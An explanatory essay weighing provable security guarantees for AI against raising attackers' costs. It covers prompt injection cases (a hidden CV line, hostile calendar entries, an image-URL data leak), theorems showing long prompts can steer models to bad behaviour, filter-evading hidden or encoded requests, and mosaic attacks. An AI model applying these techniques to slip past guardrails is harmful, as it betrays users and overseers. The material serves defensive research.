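# Can AI Systems Be Guaranteed Secure, or Only Made Costlier to Attack?

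## What a security guarantee is, and what it means to raise the cost of attack

AI security is the branch of computer security that deals with how attackers get AI systems to do what their owners or users don't want, and how the owners can stop them. Most current work concerns large language models, which are programs that continue a text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot run on such models. The attacker may be a user who talks a chatbot into writing malware, or a stranger who plants a sentence on a web page to make somebody else's AI assistant send out private files.

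Some researchers hold that engineers can give AI systems security guarantees. A security guarantee is a proven claim that no attack of a stated kind succeeds, or that such attacks succeed no more often than a stated rate. Other researchers hold that defenders can only make attacks cost more than they are worth. Cost here includes money, time, skill, computing power and the risk of punishment.

### Microsoft's argument that the work never ends

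Microsoft's AI red team stated the second view in January 2025. A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before hostile attackers do, and this one had tested more than 100 generative AI products. The last of its eight lessons was that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete". An earlier workshop version, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, stated more bluntly that AI safety and security will never be "solved".

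The red team gave three reasons. People make mistakes, so somebody will eventually misconfigure even a well-built system. Some adversaries have enough resources to get through almost any defence. Finally, a language model assigns a small but nonzero probability to many bad outputs, and theoretical work suggests that for any such output some prompt, though a long one, will produce it. Training the model to refuse makes that prompt harder to find but doesn't eliminate it. The first two reasons apply to every computer system. The red team's goal, also taken from ordinary cybersecurity, is to make a successful attack cost much more than the attacker would gain.

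Its remedies were economics, break-fix cycles and regulation. Economics matters because an attacker who expects to lose money has no reason to start. In a break-fix cycle, testers attack the system, engineers repair what the testers found, and the two steps repeat until the cheap attacks are gone. Regulation can require companies to adopt stricter security practices, and it can expose attackers to prosecution. The team expected engineers to largely contain today's attacks without eliminating them, as happened with the buffer overflow, an old software flaw.

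Hardly anyone who works on security guarantees promises safety from everyone in all circumstances, and all three grounds are strong reasons to doubt such a promise. Explaining what people in the field do promise requires a few terms.

### The terms

A language model on its own only produces text. With tools, such as a mailbox, a calendar or a browser, it becomes an agent, which can act. If you ask an agent to send today's schedule to your boss, it will read the calendar, then write and send the email.

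A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. In *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, Ho gives the example of a customer service tool that someone coaxes into generating offensive content.

The victim of a prompt injection is usually an innocent user of the system. The attacker writes text that the model will read while working, and the model follows it as if the user had written it. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* describes a recruiter's tool that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for an interview. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's line as one piece of text and has no reliable way to separate them.

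A guardrail is a rule, filter or classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs, for example a filter that blocks requests for malware.

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker can see, change and spend, and of what counts as success. In one possible threat model for the agent with the mailbox, the attacker can send the user calendar invitations but can't type into her chat window or touch her computer, and wins if the agent emails anything to an outside address. If any of these conditions changes, the engineer has a different problem to solve.

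### The three parts of a guarantee

In their cryptography textbook, Katz and Lindell ask for an exact definition of security, a precise statement of any unproven assumption (which should be as small as possible), and a rigorous proof that the definition is met under that assumption. A security guarantee for an AI system likewise has to specify the attacks it covers, the assumptions it rests on and the property it promises, because nobody can check the claim if any of these is missing.

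A recent theorem about break-fix cycles has all of them in plain view. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, consider a fixed, finite list of N possible attacks. They assume that in every round of testing each attack still open has at least a probability ε of turning up, that engineers really repair whatever turns up, and that later updates never undo a repair. The property is that the defender has closed the entire list, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

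t ≥ ln(N/δ) / ε

rounds. The reasoning is short. One attack survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t, so the chance that any of the N survives is at most N(1 − ε)^t, and this shrinks towards zero. With a million attacks, ε at one in a hundred and a 1% tolerance for failure, the formula gives 1,843 rounds.

The result is encouraging for defenders, but its condition on ε is demanding. If a million attacks are open and each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of discovery, the testers must on average find ten thousand of them in the first round. The assumption about repairs is also strong, since, as Majumdar and Chavan point out, further training can disrupt protection a model already had. The proof is sound, but its value to somebody running a real system depends on whether its assumptions hold there, which the proof cannot establish.

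Whether the list of attacks is fixed matters just as much. Majumdar and Chavan also consider a list that grows, as it does when a model accepts longer and longer conversations. Each attack is still repaired eventually, but there may never be a day when all of them have been repaired, so a persistent attacker can keep switching to one that still works.

The calendar agent shows the same thing in a single piece of software. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the agent must write down its plan before it reads anything untrustworthy. For the request "send today's schedule to my boss", the plan has two steps: read today's calendar, then write an email to the boss's address. Ordinary software holds the agent to that plan. A hostile calendar entry therefore can't add a step or change the recipient,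 but it can still rewrite the body of the email. If the user has carelessly pasted an attacker's text into her request, the attacker can also influence the plan.

| What the attacker controls | What counts as success | Result for this agent |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar entry | The agent emails an outside address | The guarantee holds |
| A calendar entry | The boss receives a false schedule | Open to attack |
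| Text that the user pastes into her request | The agent does something she never wanted | Open to attack |

Whether an agent is secure depends on which row is meant. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first row while a critic demonstrates the second on the same agent.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious use of the word "guarantee". The paper is about safety, which is wider than security because it includes harm that no attacker intended. Its guarantee needs a specification (a mathematical description of which effects on the world are acceptable), a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings) and a verifier that produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. A proof for all inputs qualifies, and so does a sound upper limit on the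 probability of a violation. Where neither is available, an estimate of such a limit qualifies if it converges as the verifier uses more computing power.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests alone because a tester who finds no failure has not shown that there is none. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, they note, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. Tests also assume that the future resembles the test. A self-driving car may cover a million miles without trouble, but that figure no longer applies if other drivers learn to bully it. The assumption is weakest when there are attackers, because they look for inputs that the testers missed. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the situation to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per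 decade. The comparison somewhat favours their side, since bridges mostly have to withstand natural forces rather than people looking for weak points. But it illustrates their aim, which is a number that a regulator could hold a developer to.

### Cryptography guarantees a cost

The standard example of provable security is encryption, and in practice its guarantee is about how much computation an attack would take. One old cipher, the one-time pad, is unbreakable however many computers the eavesdropper owns, but it needs a fresh secret random key as long as each message. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) set out the idea of two strangers agreeing on a secret key over a line that others can hear. The eavesdropper had to find it "computationally infeasible to compute the key from the information overheard". Practical encryption of this kind gives a weaker guarantee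 than the one-time pad, because anyone with enough time can try every key.

The security comes from how long the search takes. A 128-bit key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who tries a trillion keys a second would need about 3.4 × 10^26 seconds to try them all. That is about 10^19 years, several hundred million times the age of the universe. On average, the attacker would find the key in half that time.

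Each added bit doubles the number of keys and therefore the attacker's work, while the defender only has to store one more digit. If attackers' machines became a million times faster, 20 more bits would cancel the gain. The common cipher AES, for example, comes with 128-bit and 256-bit keys. The longer key requires 14 rounds of scrambling on each block of data instead of 10, so the defender does 40% more computation and the attacker has to search 3.4 × 10^38 times as many keys. In general, the attacker's work grows exponentially with the length of the key, while the defender's grows roughly in proportion to it.

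Like any other guarantee, this one covers specific attackers, those who must work from what they overhear, and it assumes that the key is random, that its owner keeps it secret, and that no method is faster than trying the keys one by one. Any of these assumptions can fail. Mathematicians found faster methods against Diffie and Hellman's key exchange, which make the attacker's work grow more slowly than exponentially with key length, so users of that system need much longer keys. A thief who copies the key from a laptop doesn't need the 10^19 years. Cryptography faces human error and rich adversaries, as AI does, but people still reasonably call its security a guarantee because the promise is exact and breaking it within its threat model would take more resources than anyone has.

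The two sides of the dispute therefore overlap a good deal. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) deals with devices inside AI chips that would enforce rules on how the chips' owners use them. Although its title refers to "guarantees", the paper counts such a device as secure enough when getting around it costs more than doing so brings in "for most actors in most circumstances".

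Microsoft seeks guarantees against some attacks and tries to make others harder. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025), published six months after its red team's paper, distinguishes probabilistic defences, which lower the chance that an attack works, from deterministic ones, which can rule out a particular attack whatever the model does. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible because they offer "hard guarantees". For example, Johann Rehberger, an outside security researcher, reported that an injected instruction could leak a user's data through the web address of an image. Microsoft blocked the leak with a fixed rule that works even if the model follows the instruction, but the guarantee covers only that route. Microsoft has only probabilistic tools for detecting injected text, and it says they are meant to make the attack harder.

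### Whether any AI defence has a gap like that

An AI defence would settle much of the dispute if it worked like lengthening a cryptographic key, where a small added cost to the defender multiplies the attacker's cost and the defender can repeat the step at will. The published research makes such a defence hard to look for. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) sorted papers on defending agents by how they treat cost, and found that only 18, just under a fifth, report security, delay, usefulness and cost together. The largest group discusses cost only in words or theory.

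Where figures for AI defences exist, they are far weaker than cryptography's. In the same survey, a defence named IPIGuard brings the attackers' success rate below 1%, using 14,605 tokens (the pieces of text by which providers bill for model use) and 13.88 seconds per task, with the agent completing 67.7% of its ordinary work. That is a good result for an AI defence. A success rate over a set of test attacks isn't quite the same as a chance per try, so it can only be converted roughly into a key length. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, the protection would equal a key of under seven bits, far short of 128, and an attacker with a hundred tries would get in about 63% of the time.

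Defending against an attack can cost more than mounting it. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) describes attacks that recover a neural network's secrets from the physical signals a chip gives off. A laboratory can mount these with off-the-shelf equipment, but the defence may require redesigning the hardware. The economic model in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) points in a similar direction. A firm's best level of defence spending per unit of AI in use is √(λθ) − 1, where λ is the loss from a breach, θ is the system's capability, and their product exceeds one. If that product rises from 4 to 16, the best level of spending rises from 1 unit to 3. By contrast, a defender who relies on a cryptographic key needs only two more bits to offset an attacker who becomes four times stronger. The square root follows from the model's assumed functional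 form, which nobody has measured in the field, so the result is better read as an illustration than a forecast.

The best candidates for a guarantee are fixed rules outside the model. If an agent must stick to its plan, a million hostile calendar entries are no better than one at changing the recipient of its email. In that narrow respect, the rule is stronger than a cryptographic key, which an attacker can find with enough time. But the rule also makes the agent less useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say their designs work by preventing agents from doing arbitrary tasks, and an agent that can't change its plan after reading an email can't help when the email contains a good reason to change it. The defender also can't strengthen this protection in small steps, as they could by adding bits to a key. Preventing an attacker from falsifying the content of the email to the boss requires a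 different defence, which limits the agent in its own way.

### Who holds what

Among those who seek guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to bear the burden of proving, with numbers, that those systems are safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect no reliable guarantee for general-purpose agents that run on today's language models, but argue that a restricted system can be secure even if the model inside it is vulnerable. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, from Microsoft's research arm, seeks guarantees by controlling where an agent may send data, and includes a formal model for working out which properties such control can enforce.

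Microsoft's red team wants attacks to cost more than they earn. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" and aims to keep raising the cost of exploitation. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, regards prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after every defence is in place, and recommends fixed limits on what the system can do. Majumdar and Chavan ask how little a defender can spend on finding and repairing weaknesses and still deter a rational attacker. Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a mathematical proof to argue that no finite set of guardrails withstands every hostile prompt. NIST reports that he wants defenders to make attacks "financially prohibitive" instead.

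## Proofs that no set of guardrails can stop every attack

Vassilev's claim is the most sweeping of the theoretical results against guardrails, but the mathematics behind it, though real, concerns a different question and doesn't prove the claim. NIST nevertheless announced it as a mathematical proof, and Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* repeated it to security professionals without testing it. An actual proof would rule out any security guarantee that depends on filtering prompts, which would settle much of the dispute.

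### From Gödel's theorem to guardrails

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent, finite set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin gave a version of this result about the length of computer programs. A short program can print some long texts, such as "ab" repeated a million times. For most texts, however, the shortest program that prints them is about as long as the text itself. Chaitin proved that, beyond a certain length, no fixed system of proof can show that any particular text is one of these.

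*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) applies Chaitin's argument to the set of prompts that are unacceptable under an organisation's policy. It treats every guardrail as a "checker", which takes a statement and a supposed proof of it, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid.

1. The set of forbidden prompts is infinite. Anyone who has one forbidden prompt can put a harmless sentence about the weather in front of it and get a longer one.
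2. Pick a number n. For a forbidden prompt x, let T be the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", with length measured in bits. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. T is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Now write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first. It prints the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T.
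4. This search program is short. The number n occurs in it once and takes up about log₂ n bits, which is 30 bits when n is a billion. The rest has a fixed length. For large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n.
5. If the search ever printed an x, a program shorter than n would have printed a prompt that, by an accepted proof, no such program can print. So the search never ends. The checker accepts no proof of T for any x, even though T is true of infinitely many.

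All of this is sound, but it doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some hostile prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement is about how long a program must be to print x. A filter doesn't need that fact to determine whether x is forbidden, which is a separate question and may be very easy to answer.

Suppose the policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, and for nearly all of them no checker can prove that producing the prompt requires a long program. Vassilev's theorem is true of this policy, but a filter that searches for the word still blocks every forbidden prompt.

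The search program in step 3 makes the gap plainer still. As written, it has to run through all forbidden prompts up to a given length, so it needs a routine that can tell forbidden prompts from permitted ones. That routine would be a perfect filter. (A cleverer search could manage with a routine that merely lists forbidden prompts in some order, but nothing in the argument rules out the better routine.)

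Vassilev could fairly answer that organisations want to ban requests for help with bombs, not a word, and that a user can make such a request without using the word. His preprint includes an informal argument along these lines, which is more persuasive than the theorem. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a question about history or academic cryptography, or a request for attack instructions, and the sentence alone doesn't show which. People can hide an intention in endless ways, but a filter has a finite set of rules. This is a good reason to expect filters to make mistakes, but it rests on experience with language and with attacks, so its strength depends on how often real filters fail.

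A simpler problem with the claim as NIST announced it is that a finite guardrail can stop every attack by blocking every prompt. Any true theorem of this kind therefore has to assume that the guardrail lets useful prompts through. Vassilev's definition of alignment includes that condition, since it requires the system to process acceptable prompts as well as block undesirable ones, but his proof never uses it.

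### Real models read prompts of limited length

Vassilev also offers a version for real systems, whose context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) is limited. This version is harder to defend, because a length limit leaves only finitely many prompts, and a finite set always has a perfect filter in principle, a list of everything forbidden. Nobody could write that list, since 26 letters and the space alone give about 10^143 texts of 100 characters. Vassilev observes that Earth doesn't have the resources to test every prompt. That is a strong argument about resources, but it doesn't prove that a perfect filter would be impossible if resources were unlimited.

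The proof also fails for guards of realistic size. The "fixed length" in step 4 includes the checker's code, because the search program has to run it, so the contradiction arises only if n is larger than the guard. A modest guard model with a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about two gigabytes at two bytes each. A window of a million tokens holds about four million characters, or four megabytes, and a program slightly larger than that can print any prompt that fits in the window, simply by containing it. At such an n, T is therefore false of every prompt, and there is no unproved truth to find. Vassilev considers the case in which T is false and counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker accepts no proof, but a good checker should accept no proof of a false statement.

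*IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026 (Vassilev, 2026). In the published abstract, Vassilev still claims "information-theoretic limitations" on AI security but no longer mentions Gödel, as he did in the preprint's abstract. NIST's announcement discusses Gödel at length. Majumdar and Chavan, whose reply comes below, accept the theorem as given and dispute only its relevance to defences that change.

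### When a perfect filter can exist

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a theorem about when a filter on a model's outputs can enforce a policy perfectly. The paper treats a policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts and calls a filter, or guard, "exact" if it blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. If the model can produce any finite text given some prompt, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that some algorithm can determine, for every text, whether the policy forbids it.

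If an algorithm can decide whether any given text is forbidden, it can serve as an exact guard. Conversely, anyone with an exact guard can decide whether a text is forbidden by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce it, then checking whether the guard blocks that prompt.

If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, an engineer could correct them with a list of exceptions and get an exact guard, which undecidability rules out. Fixing such a guard one text at a time therefore never removes every mistake. A guard that lets no forbidden text through must also block infinitely many permitted ones. These limits still apply if the guard is a language model or uses randomness.

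Everything then depends on which policies are decidable. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would delete the user's files is not, because of Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a final instruction to delete the files is added to any harmless program, the new program deletes them exactly when the original would have stopped. An algorithm that could always detect file deletion would therefore solve the halting problem. Amer and colleagues conclude that policies are also undecidable when they depend on whether a text is true, or on what it would lead an idealised reader to do.

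The same ban is much easier to enforce on a program while it runs. A monitor that sees each action before it happens can let the program run until it tries to delete a file, then stop it. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor exactly enforces any policy that bans a specified set of harmful actions, as long as it sees every action and can stop each one. They conclude that designers should control an agent's actions rather than judge the text of requests in advance.

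Amer and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem puts no lower limit on the average error rate. A guard that got exactly one text wrong at each length would make infinitely many mistakes, but among texts of 100 letters and spaces it would err only once in 10^143. Exact enforcement also remains possible when outputs have a maximum length, though the computation could be enormous. Similarly, Fred Cohen proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a program is a virus, but antivirus software is still worth having.

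The report by Amer and colleagues is a preprint from a university laboratory, but its central proof is short enough for a reader to check. The proof supports a narrower claim than NIST's. For certain policies about meaning or effects, no filter can block every violation and still let through everything harmless. Amer and colleagues advise policymakers to replace "never" in such policies with a tolerated error rate for a stated use and a stated adversary. That would turn the policy into a security guarantee with a threat model.

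### Codes and harmless pieces

Glukhov and co-authors had used similar mathematics in 2023, in *LLM Censorship: A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?*. According to Amer and colleagues, Glukhov's team applied Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes, to outputs that describe computer programs. The team concluded that no algorithm can always determine which of those outputs are permissible.

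Another of their results covers outputs of limited length, where a complete list of forbidden texts would exist in principle. Censorship still fails if the recipient can decode what the model writes. For example, a model can use a one-time pad, encrypting its answer with a random key that the user holds. The output is then a string of random characters that would decode to a cake recipe under another key, so no list of forbidden strings can separate the forbidden answer from the recipe. The result assumes that the model is able and willing to encode its answer and that the filter doesn't know the key. A defender could refuse all text that looks random, but that would also block honest uses of encryption.

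Glukhov and co-authors also describe Mosaic attacks, in which a user collects several permitted answers and combines them into something forbidden. A guard that checks one answer at a time can be exact by Amer and colleagues' definition and still miss such an attack, since no single answer breaks the rule. This counts as a failure if the threat model defines a successful attack as obtaining forbidden knowledge, but not if it requires obtaining a forbidden text.

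### How long a prompt has to be

The proofs discussed so far concern filters. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) instead examines what training can do to the model itself. Microsoft's red team relied on this kind of claim about the limits of training when it argued that any output with nonzero probability has some prompt that will produce it.

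Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. They then write the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before anyone has typed a prompt. Training a model to behave well makes α small. The theorem needs three conditions:

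- α is greater than zero.
- The average score of the bad part is at most γ, where γ is below zero.
- The two parts write differently enough to tell apart. In text produced by the bad part, each new sentence gives on average more than β units of evidence that the bad part wrote it. (Formally, β is a lower limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.)

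Under these conditions, a prompt exists that brings the model's average score as close to γ as the attacker likes, however small α was.

The idea is ordinary updating on evidence. A language model continues the text in front of it, so when that text resembles the work of the bad part, the weight of the bad part goes up. Each sentence multiplies the odds in its favour by roughly e^β, where e is about 2.718. After n sentences the odds are about

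α / (1 − α) × e^(βn)

which grows without limit as the prompt gets longer. A simplified calculation from this formula gives the number of sentences after which the bad part has 99% of the weight. The values of β are illustrative.

| Starting weight of the bad part (α) | Sentences needed if β = 1 | Sentences needed if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 12 | 24 |
| One in a million | 19 | 37 |
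| One in a trillion | 33 | 65 |

The table shows that the theorem, usually presented as an impossibility result, is about how much work an attack takes. Training makes attacks harder because the prompt has to be longer, but even a huge reduction in α adds little length. When β is 1, reducing α from one in a million to one in a trillion makes the bad behaviour a million times rarer, but the attacker needs only 14 more sentences. In cryptography, by contrast, a small effort by the defender multiplies the attacker's work.

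Making the two parts harder to tell apart would help more, because halving β doubles the length of the prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. Wolf and colleagues found preliminary signs that this method may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, which would raise β rather than lower it. They left this for further study.

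Wolf and colleagues prove related results for several defences. Placing instructions to behave well at the start of every conversation gives only limited protection, because the attacker can outweigh them with a longer prompt. Limiting the length of each message doesn't help if the attacker can spread the text over a conversation. Generating several answers and choosing the best-behaved one doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. They also measured plausible values for β on Meta's LLaMA family of models and built prompts by the method in their proof. The models drifted towards the bad behaviour, as predicted. The experiment shows that the mechanism operates in some real models, but it doesn't establish that every later model meets the proof's assumptions.

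The result depends mostly on the assumption about β. Any distribution can be written as a mixture, but the theorem requires the bad part to stay distinguishable however long the text becomes. It also applies to a model on its own, with no limit on the length of the whole conversation. With β at 1 and α at one in a million, ten sentences raise the bad part's weight to only about 2%, so a strict limit on total length would stop most attempts in this simplified picture. That limit would also prevent users from giving the model long documents, such as reports. A separate filter could also block these attacks, provided that it can recognise long hostile prompts.

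### Filters that are cheaper than the model

Ball and co-authors examine that proviso in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). Companies want a prompt filter to be much cheaper to run than the model behind it. Otherwise, they remark, a company might as well train a new model and use that instead.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996. Such a puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing to solve, and extra machines don't shorten the wait. In the standard design, the solver must square a number, say, a million times, each time keeping the remainder after division by a fixed large number. Each squaring needs the result of the one before it. The puzzle's maker knows the factors of the large number and can use them to reach the same answer in around two thousand steps.

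Suppose someone hides a forbidden request inside a puzzle, and hides the puzzle in the random-looking variation that ordinary prompts contain. A model with enough computing time can solve the puzzle and read the request, but a much faster filter can't, so it can't distinguish the hostile prompt from an innocent one. Ball and co-authors prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a source of hostile prompts and a model such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. A filter could still block both kinds, but then innocent users would lose their service.

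The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles have no shortcut. That is no great weakness, since most cryptography rests on similar assumptions. A more important limit is that Ball and co-authors prove only that some vulnerable model exists. They don't show whether any particular commercial model would solve such a puzzle and then follow the instructions inside. The theorem rules out a general promise that a small filter will protect any model behind it, but it doesn't predict how often a given filter will fail.

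It also leaves the defender an obvious remedy, which is to use as much computing for the filter as for the model. If both cost the same to run, adding the filter roughly doubles the cost of each request. A company that makes its model more powerful must then also pay for a more powerful filter.

### Defences that keep changing

Vassilev still thinks defence is worthwhile. He points out that his proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works. NIST reports that he wants red teams to search constantly for such prompts and engineers to use the findings to update the guardrails. He also wants operators to be ready to limit the damage and recover quickly.

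Majumdar and Chavan model the searching and updating mathematically. They accept that any fixed defence may miss some attack, but argue that real defences change. Their simplest example is an infinite numbered list of attacks and a defence that blocks the first attack in round one, the first two in round two, and so on. Some attacks still work in every round, but each attack on the list is eventually blocked permanently.

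A defender can eventually block every attack on a finite list. Majumdar and Chavan notice that this seems to conflict with Vassilev's theorem for finite windows, because if every possible checker missed an attack on a finite list, no series of updates could ever block them all. They answer that the two results must concern different lists or different kinds of defence. The results are also compatible because Vassilev's unprovable statements are about the length of programs and don't rule out blocking every attack on a finite list.

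How long finishing takes depends on the testing. In the example from the previous section, each open attack had at least a one-in-a-hundred chance of turning up in every round, and 1,843 rounds were enough. Majumdar and Chavan also work through a far less generous case. Each round consists of a single test, which picks one of N attacks at random, and engineers repair that attack if it is still open. When k attacks remain, a test finds one of them with probability k/N, so the next repair takes N/k rounds on average. Adding up these waits from k = N down to k = 1 gives

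N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

rounds in total. For a million attacks, that is about 14.4 million rounds. The first half of the attacks fall in around 693,000 rounds, while the last one alone takes a million rounds on average. At one test per second, with instant repairs, the whole job would take 167 days.

If the million attacks instead fall into 1,000 families of 1,000, and one repair closes a whole family, the same formula applies with 1,000 in place of a million. The expected total drops to about 7,500 rounds, or two hours at one test per second. Without such repairs, the defender would have to run tests about 1,900 times as fast to finish in the same time. Removing the shared cause of many attacks therefore helps the defender far more than blocking a particular wording.

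The families have to be easy to find, though. If random testing has only a one-in-a-million chance per round of hitting a certain family, finding that family alone takes a million rounds on average. Repairs can be imperfect as long as a failed one doesn't undo earlier protection. If only half of the attempted repairs work, the expected wait for each family doubles. Testers' chance of finding an attack can also decline over time, as long as it declines slowly. If the chance in round t is 1/t, they will eventually find the attack, but if it is 1/t² from the second round on, there is a 50% chance that they never will. A company that keeps a red team but uses it less and less may run the same risk.

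A defence that refuses all input is a problem for this theorem too, because it covers the whole list before testing starts. Majumdar and Chavan address this with a practical check for updates, in which every new version must block a growing collection of known attacks and let through a collection of harmless prompts. They built a small demonstration in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It verifies behaviour only on the collected cases, and extending the guarantee to a whole family of attacks would require a separate argument.

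If new attacks keep becoming possible, engineers may never repair them all, even if their repairs last and each attack keeps some fixed chance of being discovered. For any given limit on conversation length, they will eventually close every attack that fits within it, but by then the limit may have risen. Suppose two new attacks become possible in each round and engineers repair the oldest open one. After 1,000 rounds, they have repaired 1,000 attacks and another 1,000 are open. The number of open attacks grows by one each round, even though every attack is eventually repaired.

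Majumdar and Chavan's coverage theorems don't limit the number of attacks open at any moment, so the outcome depends on whether defenders close families of attacks faster than new ones appear. Nobody can derive that from the mathematics. Some attacks are also discovered through real incidents, so the repair protects only later victims.

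## Certificates for the model itself

Certified robustness means having a proof, called a certificate, that a model's output stays the same for every change to the input within a stated size. The certificate covers even inputs that nobody has tried, whereas testing and repair deal with attacks as they turn up. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed classes such as "dog" or "lorry". An attacker can often change a classifier's answer by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

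### Randomised smoothing

The best-known certificate for large networks comes from randomised smoothing. Others had proposed the method, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much it guarantees. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where 0 is dark and 1 is full brightness.
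2. Run the classifier on each copy and count the answers as votes.
3. Return the class with the most votes, or abstain if its lead could be luck.
4. From the votes, work out a lower limit pA on the winner's true share and an upper limit pB on the share of any other class.

No change to the picture smaller than R can then alter the winner, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations from its centre. If pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, Φ⁻¹ gives about 2.33 and −2.33. With σ at 0.5, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

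The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value. A budget of 1.16 lets an attacker change one value completely, 100 values by about 30 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or 1,000 values by about 9 steps. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and an attacker who spreads the budget evenly over all of them can change each by only three quarters of a step.

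The proof relies on the votes shifting slowly, because a small change to the picture leaves the new cloud of noisy copies largely overlapping the old one. In the worst case for the defender, a flat boundary separates the two answers, with 99% of the cloud on the right side. That boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations from the picture, or 1.16 when σ is 0.5, so the attacker has to move the picture that far to force a tie. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other classifier with the same vote shares is easier to fool, and that the vote shares alone can't justify a larger radius.

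The theorem assumes nothing about the network inside, so it works for large ones. But nobody can compute the true vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. Certifying a picture this way took 110 seconds on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and left at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. An attacker who stays within R can also push the vote close to a tie and make the system abstain, which may be enough for someone trying to disrupt a service.

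Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right with a certificate of at least the stated radius. On ImageNet it was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. The classifier used for the 3.0 figure got only 44% of unaltered pictures right, compared with 67% for the one used at 0.5.

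More computing is a poor substitute for more noise. Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, certifying a radius of 2σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 300 copies. A radius of 3σ takes about 5,100, 4σ about 218,000 and 5σ about 24 million. Each equal increase in the distance an attacker has to cover multiplies the defender's work, which is the reverse of what happens when a cryptographic key is lengthened.

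### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later progress came from cleaning the noisy copies before classifying them. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits the best results to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports new records on three standard datasets, including ImageNet, after training the classifier to handle the denoiser's errors.

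*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher figures on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. It measures a change to a picture by adding up the sizes of the changes to its pixel values. At a total of 3.0, its certified accuracy is 81.0%, compared with 29.2% for an earlier method. These figures need some caution because the method replaces the network near each picture with a linear approximation, and a certificate for the approximation applies to the real network only if the approximation error is small enough.

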